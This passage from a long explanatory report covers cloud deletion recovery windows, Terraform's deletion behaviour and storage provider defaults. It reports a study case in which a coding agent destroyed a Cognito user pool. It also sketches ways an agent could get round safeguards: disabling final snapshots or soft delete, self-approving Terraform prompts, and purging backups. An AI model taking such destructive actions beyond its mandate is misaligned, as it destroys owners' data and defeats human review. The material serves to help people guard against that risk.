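Storage cost is a weaker reason, at least for short windows. Meirelon's 116-megabyte volume cost about two cents a month, or roughly 17 cents per gigabyte. At that price, keeping a deleted terabyte for two more days costs about $11, which is trivial compared with losing a production database. The cost is higher for a company that deletes data constantly, because it must store each day's deletions for the length of the window. A team that deletes a hundred ten-gigabyte test databases a day, or one terabyte, would be storing two terabytes at any time with a 48-hour window, at about $350 a month, and 30 terabytes with a 30-day window, at about $5,000 a month.

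When deleted storage stays recoverable, customers can run into storage limits before the price becomes a problem. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan had deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it. Railway refused because the deleted volume still counted towards the plan's limit, and the customer was told that there was no way to force the deletion through early. By contrast, Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes a deletion that stops the billing and that the customer cannot undo.

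### Destroying the key on purpose

A cloud customer who wants data permanently deleted cannot shred the provider's disks, and may not know how many copies exist or where they are. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem by destroying the encryption key instead of the stored bytes. If all the copies depend on one key, destroying it makes them all unreadable at once, including backups that nobody remembers.

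US government guidance recognises cryptographic erasure as a way to sanitise a storage device, which means treating it so that nobody can feasibly recover its data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current revision of NIST's SP 800-88 and replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It refers readers to outside standards for most other techniques, but NIST (2025) kept and expanded its own guidance on cryptographic erasure. The guidance now covers more types of key, explains how to destroy the key itself, and clarifies when an organisation may rely on a key managed outside the storage device, which NIST calls only "potentially acceptable".

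That caution matters for cloud customers, who usually leave both the data and the keys with a provider and cannot inspect the hardware to see whether a copy of the key survives. The revision also covers how an organisation can come to trust a vendor's implementation, according to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the NIST bulletin that announced it. Destroying a key does not erase copies that were never encrypted, such as a spreadsheet someone exported last year.

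Cryptographic erasure can also ease the conflict between backups and privacy law. A company could encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and store the keys apart from the backups. It could then erase a customer's records by destroying that customer's key, without changing the backups. However, NIST's guidance is about storage media and does not settle whether a European regulator would accept this as erasure in a particular case.

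Destroying an encryption key is useful because one command can make every copy of the data it protects unrecoverable, wherever the owner has stored them. That also makes it dangerous in the wrong hands, so key services usually impose a waiting period before they destroy a key.

### A delay before the end

Deletions on Railway still become permanent after 48 hours, when, Abdelwahab writes, the company destroys the bytes on disk and leaves nothing behind. He is asking for time to change one's mind, and most people who need a final deletion can wait two days for it. Storage companies had reached similar compromises before agents came along. NetApp, for example, keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default.

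The remaining disagreement is over who may end the grace period early. A company that has just exposed patients' records can reasonably ask for immediate deletion, but Railway's customers must ask staff to do this for a volume. If the same credential could both delete a volume and end its grace period, an agent trying to free up storage quota might do both. Allowing only a person with a separate login to end the grace period would meet the urgent cases without letting agents bypass it.

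The right length for a grace period depends on how soon somebody would miss the data. Crane needed ten minutes. If an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour grace period ends at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A company that opens the archive once a quarter may not notice for months, long after a grace period of a few days has ended. According to Railway's documentation, only exports stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a project or volume. Railway recommends a scheduled export much like Grigorev's, along with regular test restores. Its worked example creates the storage for those exports inside the same project, which seems to defeat the purpose. The page also allows for storage outside Railway, which is safer.

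## How Terraform can delete more than its user intended

Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan before running it, and Agunbiade wants colleagues to review each one as well. A plan often reveals a mistaken deletion because it lists every resource that Terraform itself is about to delete. But a careful reader can still approve a disastrous plan, because Terraform may have built it from the wrong state file, or the plan may not show what the deletion will do to backups.

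### How Terraform decides what to delete

Terraform works from the configuration (the text files), the state file and the real resources in the cloud. It reaches the cloud through plug-ins, such as those for AWS and Azure, which turn its instructions into API calls. HashiCorp calls these plug-ins "providers", a word also commonly used for the cloud companies.

Planning begins with a refresh. Terraform looks up each resource listed in the state file in the cloud account, using its identifier, and updates the recorded settings. If an engineer has made a server larger by hand, the refresh records the new size. The refresh doesn't search the account for resources that are missing from the state file. Terraform then compares the refreshed state with the configuration.

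| In the configuration? | In the state file? | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | create the resource, even if one like it already exists |
| no | yes | delete the resource |
| yes | yes, with the same settings | nothing |
| yes | yes, with different settings | change or replace the resource |
| no | no | nothing, even if the resource exists |

`terraform plan` prints the proposed changes and stops. `terraform apply` makes a new plan, prints it and waits for the user to type "yes". `terraform destroy` also waits for a "yes", but it plans to delete everything in the state file, even if the configuration doesn't list it. An engineer who runs it in a folder whose configuration describes only a test site can therefore delete a production database if the state file includes that database.

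Terraform orders its changes using a dependency graph, a map of which resources refer to which others. If a server uses a database and both sit in a network, Terraform creates the network, then the database, then the server. It deletes them in the opposite order, running up to ten operations at once by default. The network has to go last because AWS refuses to delete a network that is still in use. Terraform does not reverse the deletions it has already made, so someone who interrupts a destroy after a few minutes may save the network but lose the database, even though the network is the one the code could have rebuilt.

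Other infrastructure tools follow much the same cycle. OpenTofu, which split from Terraform in 2023, uses the same commands and state file but adds an option to encrypt the file. Pulumi, in which engineers describe resources in ordinary programming languages, does not refresh its state by default, so its preview can miss manual changes.

AWS's own tool, CloudFormation, differs more from Terraform because AWS keeps the record of what the tool manages, so users can't lose a state file along with an old laptop. When a customer deletes a whole CloudFormation setup, AWS also takes a final snapshot of most managed databases unless the configuration disables this.

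### Eight resources and three state files

Suppose a small shop's configuration lists eight resources: a network, two subnets (sections of the network), a firewall, a database, a storage bucket, a server and a load balancer. All eight are running, and the database holds two years of orders. The configuration doesn't specify the resources' names, so a second set can exist alongside the first.

An engineer opens the configuration on a new laptop that has no state file. Terraform plans to create eight resources and destroy none. The plan looks safe, and applying it does no immediate harm, but the account now holds eight empty duplicates alongside the eight resources in production. Terraform writes a new state file that records only the duplicates.

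The engineer now wants to remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`. What the command removes depends on which state file is in the folder.

| State file | Command | Terraform's summary | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | apply | 8 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy | production and the duplicates |
| lists the duplicates | destroy | 0 to add, 0 to change, 8 to destroy | production |
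| old copy that lists production | destroy | 0 to add, 0 to change, 8 to destroy | the empty duplicates |

The two destroy commands produce the same summary. They also show the same labels, such as `aws_db_instance.orders` for the database, because both state files came from the same configuration. Only details further down differ, such as the database's identifier and network address. An engineer who expects eight deletions and counts eight in the plan will approve deleting production. To notice the mistake, the engineer would have to compare the database's address with the one the live shop uses.

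The loss of DataTalks.Club's database followed this sequence, except that nobody read a plan before the destroy command ran.

Terraform can catch a swapped state file if the engineer saves the plan and then applies it. Each state file contains an identifier for its history and a serial number that goes up with each change, and Terraform rejects a saved plan if either no longer matches the current state. It would reject a plan made from the duplicates' state if somebody then copied the old production state into the folder. Running `terraform destroy` directly doesn't give this protection, because it makes a new plan from whatever state file it finds.

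### Deleting by editing

Terraform can also delete a database during an ordinary `terraform apply`, even when the state file is correct and the configuration still lists the database. This happens when Terraform makes a change by replacement, deleting the resource and creating a new one.

Terraform sometimes replaces a resource because cloud services let customers choose some settings only when they create it. On AWS, for example, a customer can enlarge a running database but cannot switch on encryption for its existing storage. If an engineer adds the encryption setting to the configuration to make the data safer, Terraform can match the configuration only by building a new database, which is empty.

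A plan marks a replacement with `-/+`, the words "must be replaced", and "forces replacement" beside the setting responsible. In the shop's case, the summary would be "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". The shop has eight resources before and after the change, and the database keeps its label, so a hurried reader could mistake the replacement for an update.

Replacing one resource can require replacing others. If the engineer edits the one line that sets the network's main address range, Terraform must replace the network. A subnet cannot move to another network, and the server cannot move to another subnet, so Terraform also replaces both subnets and the server. Anything stored only on the server's main disk is normally deleted too. The plan lists each of these replacements.

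When Terraform replaces a resource, by default it deletes the old one before creating the new one. Pulumi and CloudFormation normally create the new one first, so the old one survives if the creation fails. If the resource is a database and the creation succeeds, they delete the old database without moving its contents to the new one. CloudFormation's default final snapshot doesn't cover replacements, because the setting for them is separate from the one for deletions.

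Whether an edit forces a replacement can also depend on the version of the plug-in, so an engineer cannot rely on remembering which edits are safe. For example, NewReleases' *hashicorp/terraform-provider-azurerm v4.48.0*, a copy of release notes for the Azure plug-in, lists a network log setting for which changing the value used to force a replacement and no longer does.

### The deleted user pool

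*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent caused a loss of this kind. The developer wanted passwordless login for an application that used Cognito, AWS's sign-in service. Cognito stores an application's accounts in a directory called a user pool. The agent made several edits to the pool's Terraform configuration that recreated the pool or would have done so.

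The developer told the agent that it had destroyed existing user data. An error then showed the developer that the agent's next changes would have deleted the user pool again. The agent agreed and wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The developer reverted the code, had to recover the state by hand, and told the agent to plan a recovery without carrying anything out.

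Tang and colleagues do not name the agent or show which setting it changed. A likely candidate is the setting for whether people sign in with an email address or a phone number, since passwordless login often works by sending a code to one of them. AWS does not let customers change that setting on an existing pool, so Terraform would have to replace the pool. The new pool would have a different identifier and no users. Cognito does not export passwords, so even an owner with a separate list of accounts would have to ask people who used passwords to set new ones.

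The researchers' classifier, a language model, labelled the episode a violation of an explicit constraint, but that label seems doubtful. The episode's summary refers to a constraint that the agent "should have" inferred once the data loss was visible, and none of the quoted messages contains an earlier instruction to keep the pool. The agent therefore may not have disobeyed any instruction when it made the first change. The plan would still have marked the replacement, but the published extract doesn't show whether anyone read the plan.

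The study covered 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The classifier labeled only 11 of these (0.07%) as having caused damage that was hard to reverse. In five of the 11, the damage affected something outside the project's files, as with the user pool.

The true share could be much higher. The classifier's severity ratings matched human judgments on only 64% of a sample. The researchers also reran 500 sessions with a different model, but they report only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, a ceiling almost 30 times the original figure. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, so the study leaves out private company projects, which probably contain much of the production infrastructure.

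About 8% of damaging episodes in command-line tools affected outside systems, compared with under 2% of those in code editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents have a wider reach because they also deploy software and call external services. Terraform is a command-line tool, so the 8% figure is probably the better guide.

### Settings that remove the way back

How much the owner can recover after a destroy depends partly on settings someone may have chosen months earlier. Three of these settings matter most on AWS. The defaults below are for version 6 of the AWS plug-in, released in 2025.

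| Setting | Default | What happens when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| `skip_final_snapshot` | false | AWS deletes a managed database without taking a last snapshot |
| `delete_automated_backups` | true | AWS deletes the database's automated backups along with it |
| `force_destroy` | false | Terraform empties a storage bucket, including old versions of files, so that it can delete the bucket |

The `skip_final_snapshot` setting is false by default. If it is false and the configuration gives no name for the final snapshot, Terraform stops with an error without deleting the database. An engineer who only wants to remove a test database can get past the error by changing the setting to true. If a colleague later copies that configuration for production, Terraform won't take a final snapshot before deleting the production database either. An agent told to finish a cleanup could make the same edit,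 since the setting's name appears in the error message.

`force_destroy` removes a similar obstacle. AWS refuses to delete a bucket that contains files, so a mistaken destroy normally fails. With the setting on, Terraform first deletes the files and all their earlier versions, so versioning doesn't help. Terraform reads both settings from the state file, so an edit to either one affects a destroy only after somebody has applied it. A reviewer may therefore see a harmless-looking change to one setting days before the deletion that depends on it.

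A careful reader can at least find these settings in the plan, because Terraform prints the recorded settings of a database or bucket it plans to delete. The equivalent settings on Azure are harder to notice.

### When Terraform cancels the soft delete

Azure's Key Vault stores passwords, certificates and encryption keys. Trend Micro, a security company, says that soft delete has been on for every key vault since February 2025 and that customers cannot turn it off. Soft delete normally gives owners at least seven days to restore a deleted vault. But when Terraform destroys a vault, its Azure plug-in can purge the vault almost immediately afterwards, and the owner can then no longer restore it.

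The setting that controls this is `purge_soft_delete_on_destroy`. HashiCorp's *Guide* for people who contribute to the plug-in uses it as a worked example. In that code the default is true, and the function that deletes a vault purges it whenever the setting is on. OpenFabr's *The Features Block*, a copy of the documentation for version 3, gives the same default for three other services:

- API Management, a gateway for a company's APIs
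- App Configuration, which stores applications' settings
- Cognitive Services accounts, which give access to Microsoft's AI services

Separate settings cover the items in a vault. According to OpenFabr's *AzureRM Provider*, version 3 also purges deleted passwords, certificates and encryption keys by default, and losing an encryption key can make an intact backup unreadable.

The plug-in has since reached version 5. HashiCorp's *Terraform AzureRM provider 5.0 now generally available* mentions no change to the purge defaults, but it lists only the release's highlights, so the defaults could have changed. The vault settings remained in version 4. Pulumi's *Provider* (2026) still lists them for its Azure package, which is built on version 4 of the Terraform plug-in, according to Pulumi's *Azure Classic v6 Migration Guide* (2026). An owner who explicitly sets the purge options to false does not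 depend on any version's default.

Few people are likely to come across these options by accident. Terraform won't run with the Azure plug-in unless the configuration contains a section called `features`, but according to IBM's *Terraform* support page, the section can be empty, which accepts all the defaults. The configuration may then contain no mention of purging. The plan doesn't mention it either, because Terraform doesn't print the plug-in's own settings there. A reviewer can therefore see that Terraform will destroy a vault, but not that this will also end Azure's recovery window.

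Purging prevents name conflicts. A soft-deleted vault keeps its name, so an engineer who destroys a test environment and rebuilds it can get an error. A test in HashiCorp's guide checks for this error when the plug-in isn't allowed to recover the old vault. But recovery is also on by default. Most teams would lose little by turning off purging, because the next rebuild would normally restore the old vault under the same name.

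Some users would lose something they need if a deleted vault were purged, but there can be good reasons to purge. In *Key vault soft delete vs purge behaviors*, a question on HashiCorp's forum, an engineer asks how to make sure that nobody can restore a deleted vault, because its secrets might otherwise reach a different user. That engineer has thought about purging, whereas someone with an empty `features` section may not know that it is optional.

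Azure's purge protection also blocks purges that Terraform requests, but it is off by default, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Azure Key Vault Purge protection is not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*.

Microsoft gave every key vault a recovery window, much as Abdelwahab wants for all infrastructure. By default, however, Terraform can use the customer's own credential to delete a vault permanently before that window ends, unless the customer has blocked it. This default complicates the argument that platforms should build in a way to undo deletions.

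One of the Azure plug-in's defaults protects resources missing from the state file. According to OpenFabr's documentation for version 3, Terraform checks by default that a resource group is empty before deleting it. HashiCorp also evidently reconsidered at least one default that favoured deletion. According to the same documentation, version 4 was to stop permanently deleting Log Analytics workspaces, which store a company's logs, unless the customer requested it.

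Another default can make a plan understate a deletion. Azure customers can create resources from a template, and Terraform may record the whole deployment as a single item. When it deletes that item, version 3 also tries to delete the resources that the template created, so the plan may count several deletions as one. For NetApp storage on Azure, Pulumi lists a similar option that deletes the backups in a backup vault when the tool destroys the vault.

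### What running the code again restores

Infrastructure-as-code makes infrastructure easy to rebuild. If Terraform has destroyed the shop's eight resources, the state file is empty but the configuration still lists all eight, so the next apply creates them again. The network, firewall and load balancer come back much as they were, apart from new identifiers and addresses.

Terraform can recreate the database with the right size and software version, and the bucket too, but not the orders or files they held. Its state file records a database's settings and not its rows, so Terraform has no copy of the orders. It can restore only data that the configuration contains, such as a settings file that it uploads to the bucket. To recover the orders, the owner has to create a database from a snapshot or an export, if one survived the destroy.

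A successful rebuild can make the loss harder to deal with. If the shop's software creates missing tables automatically, customers can start placing orders in the empty database once the website loads again. Somebody then has to merge those orders with the old data after the owner restores it. It may be wiser to keep the site offline until the owner knows which copies of the old data exist.

### What automatic approval removes

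With the `-auto-approve` option, Terraform prints its plan and starts carrying it out immediately, without waiting for the user to type "yes". The option suits an automated pipeline in which somebody has already reviewed a saved plan. If an agent uses it without such a review, no person sees the list of deletions before they begin. The printed plan can still help the owner work out afterwards what was deleted.

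Leaving Terraform's confirmation prompt on doesn't guarantee that a person will review the plan. An agent with command-line access can type "yes" itself, and a person may approve the agent's description of the change without opening the plan, as Grigorev did.

People also miss changes in plans that they do read. An engineer writes on GetShifting, a personal wiki, that upgrading the Azure plug-in changed the default values of some settings, including one that controlled upgrades for a cluster of servers. The engineer missed that change in the plan, and the cluster upgraded itself during the night. The engineer reports no data loss, but a line that marks a replacement is just as easy to miss in a long plan.

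HashiCorp says that users can now set version 5 of Terraform's Azure plug-in to validate some planned changes with Azure automatically. This reveals policy violations, exceeded quotas and invalid values before the apply begins. It would not stop a valid request to delete the wrong database, because Azure would accept it.

Reviewing a plan helps prevent loss but is not enough on its own. It works best when the reviewer checks the identifiers of anything that holds data, looks up the purge and snapshot settings, and applies the saved plan instead of making a new one. Terraform can also export a saved plan in a format that other programs can read, so a short script could hold every plan that deletes or replaces a database for review and let routine ones through. The reviewer would then have fewer plans to read and more reason to read them closely.

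## How long each cloud service keeps deleted data

A Terraform plan lists the resources to be deleted, but not how long the cloud provider will keep them afterwards, which depends on the service. Google Cloud keeps a deleted file for a week unless the owner has changed the setting, while Amazon S3 keeps nothing unless the owner has turned on versioning. For managed databases, an option in the delete request often determines what is kept.

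The table gives the terms as of October 2026. "None" means the customer cannot reverse the deletion under default settings, although separate copies made earlier may survive.

| Service | What deletion removes | Default window | Possible range | Who can restore | How it can be cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | the file | none | no fixed limit with versioning on | customer | by deleting the old versions |
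| Google Cloud Storage | a file or a whole bucket | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | customer | by turning soft delete off before the deletion, or by deleting the whole project |
| Azure Blob Storage | a file or a container of files | 7 days for accounts set up in the web portal | 1 to 365 days, or off | customer | by turning soft delete off before the deletion |
| Amazon RDS | the database and its automated backups | no expiry for a final snapshot; none if the request skips it | 0 to 35 days for automated backups, if kept | customer; AWS staff possibly for 6 days | by deleting the snapshot or backups |
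| Google Cloud SQL | the database and its backups, unless the owner chose to keep them | 30 days for a final backup; otherwise 4 days | 1 to 365 days for a final backup | customer; Google staff in the 4-day case | by deleting the backup |
| Azure SQL | the database, but not its backups | 7 days | 1 to 35 days | customer | by deleting the server as well |
| Amazon DynamoDB | the table | none; 35 days if continuous backup was on | fixed | customer | by turning continuous backup off first |
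| AWS disk | the disk, but not its snapshots | none | 1 to 7 days with Recycle Bin | customer | by removing the retention rule first |
| AWS disk snapshot | the snapshot | none | 1 to 365 days with Recycle Bin | customer | by removing the retention rule first |
| Google Cloud project | everything in it | 30 days, less for some storage | fixed | project owner | no known way |
| AWS account | everything in it | 90 days | fixed | AWS staff, at the owner's request | no known way |
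| Azure subscription | everything in it | 30 to 90 days after cancellation | fixed | customer or Microsoft staff | by deleting the cancelled subscription |
| Azure resource group | everything in it | none of its own | none | depends on each service | depends on each service |

The terms listed for DynamoDB, projects, accounts and subscriptions are long-standing, but an owner should confirm them before relying on them. Among services with a default recovery window, the most common length is seven days, which is longer than Railway's 48 hours but too short if nobody notices the loss for more than a week.

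### What a delete request does in Amazon S3

S3 stores files, called objects, in buckets. A new bucket has versioning off, so deleting a file or uploading another under the same name permanently destroys the original. AWS staff are unlikely to be able to recover it, since AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* warns that S3 generally has no way to recover deleted versions.

When versioning is on, S3 gives every upload its own version ID. Suppose a shop uploads `prices.csv` on Monday and a corrected copy on Tuesday, which becomes the current version. If an agent then asks S3 to delete `prices.csv` without specifying a version ID, S3 keeps both copies and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version and hides them.

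To most programs, this looks like a real deletion. A request for the file returns a 404 ("not found") error, and ordinary listings leave the file out. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, the error includes a header that identifies the delete marker, but a program that reads only the error code will miss it. An agent could therefore mistakenly report that a file is lost when every version of it is still in the bucket. Seeing those versions requires a separate command that lists them.

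To restore the file, the customer sends a delete request with the marker's version ID. This removes the marker and makes Tuesday's version current again. The same request with the version ID of Tuesday's file would permanently delete that file.

On the S3 web page, a user has to type "permanently delete" before removing a version of a file, but a program doesn't have to. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* includes a short Python function that deletes all of a file's versions with one line of code. This is useful to a company that has to erase a file, but an agent trying to free up space could write the same line.

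An owner can also suspend versioning. S3 then keeps the versions it already has but gives each new upload the version ID "null", and a later upload of the same file overwrites the null version. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that a plain delete request permanently removes the null version and adds a delete marker. If the shop suspended versioning on Wednesday and uploaded new prices on Thursday, deleting the file on Friday would destroy Thursday's prices but leave Monday's and Tuesday's.

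### Rules that delete old versions

AWS charges for every stored version, so owners often set lifecycle rules, which tell S3 to delete files automatically after a given time. In a versioned bucket, a rule that expires current files just adds delete markers. A rule for noncurrent versions, those replaced by a newer version or a delete marker, removes them permanently.

The second kind of rule limits how long S3 keeps noncurrent versions. Say the shop's bucket removes them after 30 days, and an agent deletes `prices.csv` on 1 June. The marker makes Tuesday's version noncurrent that day, and S3 removes it around 1 July without a second delete request. If a colleague had shortened the rule to one day to save money, the shop would have had about a day to notice the deletion. An agent with permission to edit lifecycle rules could also cause a permanent loss without deleting a file itself.

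Versioning doesn't protect files once their bucket is deleted. A bucket must be empty before anyone can delete it, so every old version and delete marker has to be permanently deleted first. Terraform does this when `force_destroy` is on. The bucket's access rules and other settings are lost too. Only a lock that prevents deletion or a copy in another bucket would preserve the files.

### Storage that keeps deleted files by default

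Google's object storage also offers versioning, but soft delete works without versioning and covers whole buckets. During the retention period, nobody can purge an individual soft-deleted file, and lifecycle rules don't affect it. Restoring the file makes a new copy and leaves the soft-deleted one in place, so an agent cannot bypass the retention period by restoring a file and deleting it again.

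Whether a deleted file can be recovered, and for how long, depends on the soft delete setting in force when it is deleted. If an owner turns soft delete off on Tuesday, files deleted on Monday keep their seven-day recovery period, but files deleted on Wednesday are permanently lost immediately. Similarly, lengthening the period doesn't extend the time left to recover files already deleted. Google Cloud says a change to the setting can take up to 30 seconds to apply, so an agent with permission to change it could turn soft delete off, wait half a minute and then delete files with no recovery window.

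Some owners deliberately turn soft delete off. Google charges for soft-deleted files and recommends storing short-lived data in a separate bucket with soft delete disabled. Google Cloud's *Use tags to set a default soft delete retention duration* describes how an organisation can also change the default for all new buckets, or turn soft delete off for them. An engineer who assumes that a bucket keeps deleted data for seven days may therefore be wrong.

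Google Cloud estimates that it can restore about 10 million files an hour, so a billion files would take around 100 hours, or just over four days. With a seven-day window, the owner of a bucket that size has less than three days to notice the deletion for the full restore to finish in time. Google advises a longer window for very large buckets. When it introduced soft delete, Google told customers who had lost a whole bucket to contact it for help, but they can now restore one themselves. The web console restores the bucket and its files together, while the command line restores an empty bucket and the customer then has to restore the files.

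Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Blob Storage, has separate soft delete settings for single files and whole containers. Customers can choose to keep deleted files for 1 to 365 days. When Microsoft released soft delete for files, it warned that the feature doesn't cover deletion of their container or the whole storage account. It added soft delete for containers in 2021, with a default of seven days for accounts created in its web portal. Microsoft's *Azure Blob storage* (2021) stresses that customers can restore a container without contacting the company.

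Microsoft turns on soft delete for files by default in storage accounts that customers create in the Azure portal. Cloudaware, a vendor of compliance checks, lists it as off by default for accounts created with other Azure tools. If that is still correct, an account that a script or an agent sets up may have no recovery window for deleted files.

### Automated backups, manual snapshots and final snapshots

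A managed database usually has more than one kind of backup, and deletion affects each of them differently. On Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, there are three:

- Automated backups, which AWS makes every day and deletes when they reach a set age. They also let the owner restore the database to a chosen moment.
- Manual snapshots, which somebody asks for, for example before a risky upgrade. AWS keeps them until somebody deletes them.
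- A final snapshot, which AWS makes as part of deleting the database. It doesn't expire either.

Of the three, automated backups are the most useful while the database is running but the least reliable after it is deleted. AWS deletes them along with the database, as it did Grigorev's, unless the deletion request includes the option to keep them. Retained backups still expire on their original schedule, which may be short, and a customer can delete them sooner. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives a default of seven days for a database created in the web console but only one day for a database created through the API or the command line.

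The final snapshot is therefore the most important copy after a deletion. AWS requires an API request to delete a database to either name the final snapshot or explicitly skip it, so an agent cannot lose it by forgetting an option. But an agent can skip it deliberately, and must skip it if the database is in a failed state. An agent that deletes a failed database to rebuild it would then leave no final snapshot.

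Two other kinds of copy can survive. If the owner has replicated automated backups to another AWS region, AWS keeps those copies even when the request deletes the local ones. If the database has a read replica (a second database that continuously copies the first) in the same region, AWS turns the replica into an independent database. An owner who set up a replica only to speed up the website may therefore still have all the data, unless the agent deleted the replica first.

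A plain delete request to Google's Cloud SQL deletes both automated and on-demand backups, so a snapshot that would survive on RDS can be lost. The owner can prevent this by choosing in advance to retain backups after deletion. Google's console also preselects a final backup in the delete dialog, but when a program deletes the database, Cloud SQL makes a final backup only if the program requests one or the owner has enabled the option for that database.

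Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether a database deleted without a final backup can be recovered. Google Cloud's *Delete instances* says customers can contact support within four days and that, if recovery is possible, the database comes back with its old backups and network addresses. The troubleshooting notes in Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* say recovery is impossible without a final backup. As with AWS's six days, the safest reading is that staff can sometimes recover deleted data but don't promise to.

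The customer has more control over a final backup. Google Cloud lets a customer extend how long it is kept to as much as a year, even after the database is gone, so extending it is a sensible first step for anyone still investigating a deletion. But the customer can also delete the backup permanently, and so can an agent whose credential includes that permission.

Microsoft's Azure SQL, by contrast, keeps a database's automated backups after the database is deleted. According to Microsoft's *Design for Azure SQL backup and recovery*, the customer can restore the deleted database to any moment within the retention period. Packt's *Restore types*, a chapter of a database handbook, gives the default retention period as seven days. According to the release notes for Azure's Chinese edition, Microsoft made the latest seven days of these backups immutable in August 2026.

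The customer can restore a deleted database only on the server that held it. An Azure SQL server is mainly a container for databases, and an agent cleaning up could well delete it too. Morillo (2022), in *Azure SQL Database backup Retention*, told a customer that anyone who had deleted the server or its resource group needed a support ticket to get the server back. Microsoft is now testing a soft delete for servers, which lets customers who have enabled it restore a deleted server without a ticket (Assaf, 2026, *Restore a deleted logical server in Azure SQL Database (preview)*).

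How long a company has to recover a deleted Azure database depends on which database service it uses. The Chinese edition of Azure's documentation gives five days for a deleted PostgreSQL server, and Microsoft's *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* adds that the restore often succeeds but isn't guaranteed. Cosmos DB has a soft delete feature, still in preview, that keeps deleted data for one day by default. An authorised user can purge the data sooner, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)*.

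Several of these defaults give more protection to people who work in a web console. RDS keeps backups longer for databases created in the console and turns on deletion protection. Cloud SQL's console preselects the final backup, and Azure's portal turns on soft delete for files. One reason for the difference is that scripts often create test resources that nobody wants to keep. But agents, like scripts, usually work through the command line or the API, so they tend to create resources with weaker protection and delete them without the prompts a person would see in the console.

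### Disks and the Recycle Bin

A virtual disk on AWS, called an EBS volume, has no recovery window by default. Its snapshots survive because AWS stores them separately, and the owner can create a new disk from one, though it won't include changes made after the snapshot. Snapshots also have no recovery window by default. AWS's *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* says that a customer can recover a deleted snapshot only if Recycle Bin was active in that region before the deletion.

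Recycle Bin is AWS's soft delete for these resources. It originally covered snapshots and machine images, the templates for new servers. In November 2025 AWS extended it to the disks themselves, so an owner can recover everything written to a disk before it was deleted (AWS, *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). AWS charges the normal price for a disk in the bin.

The recovery feature keeps deleted disks only if somebody has already created a retention rule, and each rule applies to one region. The rule can cover all disks in the region or only those with certain labels. A company that protects its disks in Frankfurt has no protection for a disk in Ireland until it adds a rule there. If a rule covers only disks labelled "production", a production disk without that label is unprotected.

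AWS's Recycle Bin can keep a deleted disk for up to seven days and a deleted snapshot for up to a year, according to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*. Regular snapshots are therefore better protection against a loss that might go unnoticed for more than a week, ideally with a Recycle Bin rule that covers the snapshots too. Google Cloud normally deletes a disk immediately and keeps only its snapshots.

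### Deleting a whole project or account

Cloud providers group resources into containers: accounts at AWS, projects at Google, and subscriptions divided into resource groups at Azure. Deleting one of these can override the recovery windows of everything inside it.

Once somebody deletes a Google Cloud project, customers can no longer use soft delete to restore its buckets or files, however long a retention period they had set. An owner can restore the project for 30 days, but Google has long warned that it may delete some resources, including storage, well before then. Google recommends keeping critical backups in a different project or placing a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion until somebody removes the lien.

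Database backups have the same weakness. Cloud SQL stores its standard backups, including those kept after a deletion, in the same project as the database. Customers who pay for Google's enhanced backups have them stored in a separate, central project, where they are more likely to survive.

An Azure resource group has no recovery window of its own, so the owner has to recover its contents service by service. A simple command may restore a key vault in the group, while a database in the same group needs its server restored first. AWS, by contrast, keeps a closed account for 90 days and will reopen it at the owner's request, but reopening it does not restore anything deleted before the account was closed.

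### Four deletions, noticed after ten days

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove unused resources. On the afternoon of Friday 2 October 2026, the agent uses the command line to delete a bucket of product photographs, a database of orders, a disk of log files and a separate project containing an old reporting system. Nobody notices until Monday 12 October, when a customer asks about an old order. The company has never changed a default setting or made its own copies.

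The outcome depends on the provider. On AWS, the nearest equivalent to the project is a separate account.

| Deleted on 2 October | On AWS, can the company restore it on 12 October? | On Google Cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| bucket | no, the files went at once | no, the window closed on 9 October |
| database | yes, if the agent kept a final snapshot | no, the deadline for asking support was 6 October |
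| disk | no | no |
| project or account | yes, if AWS reopens it | yes, but perhaps without its stored files |

On Azure, the windows for a container of files created in the portal and for the database would both have closed on 9 October.

Whether the orders can be recovered depends as much on the agent's choices as on the provider's. On AWS, the orders survive only if the agent named a final snapshot. On Google Cloud, a person deleting the database in the console would probably have left the final backup selected, and the company could then have restored the orders until the beginning of November.

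If the company had noticed the deletions by Monday 5 October, it could still have restored the bucket on Google Cloud and asked Google's staff about the database. On AWS, it would have lost the bucket and disk the previous Friday afternoon.

The company could have avoided most of these losses by changing a few settings. A 30-day window on the Google bucket would have saved the photographs, as would a second copy of the S3 bucket. Recycle Bin keeps disks for at most seven days, so it would not have saved the disk, but a snapshot from before the deletion would have. A longer window on the Google bucket would not have helped, however, if the bucket and database had been inside the deleted Google project.

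In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, a post on Google's developer forum, xingl724 asked whether any copy of the database might remain after the seven-day retention period had passed. The person who replied could only suggest contacting support, although the four days Google allows for such requests had also passed.

The example gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Google's and Microsoft's storage shows that a platform can make deletion reversible by default at very large scale, as Abdelwahab wants. But a provider has to pick one default for every customer, so an owner who might not notice a loss for more than a week has to lengthen the recovery window or keep separate copies.

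### A deletion that no customer requested

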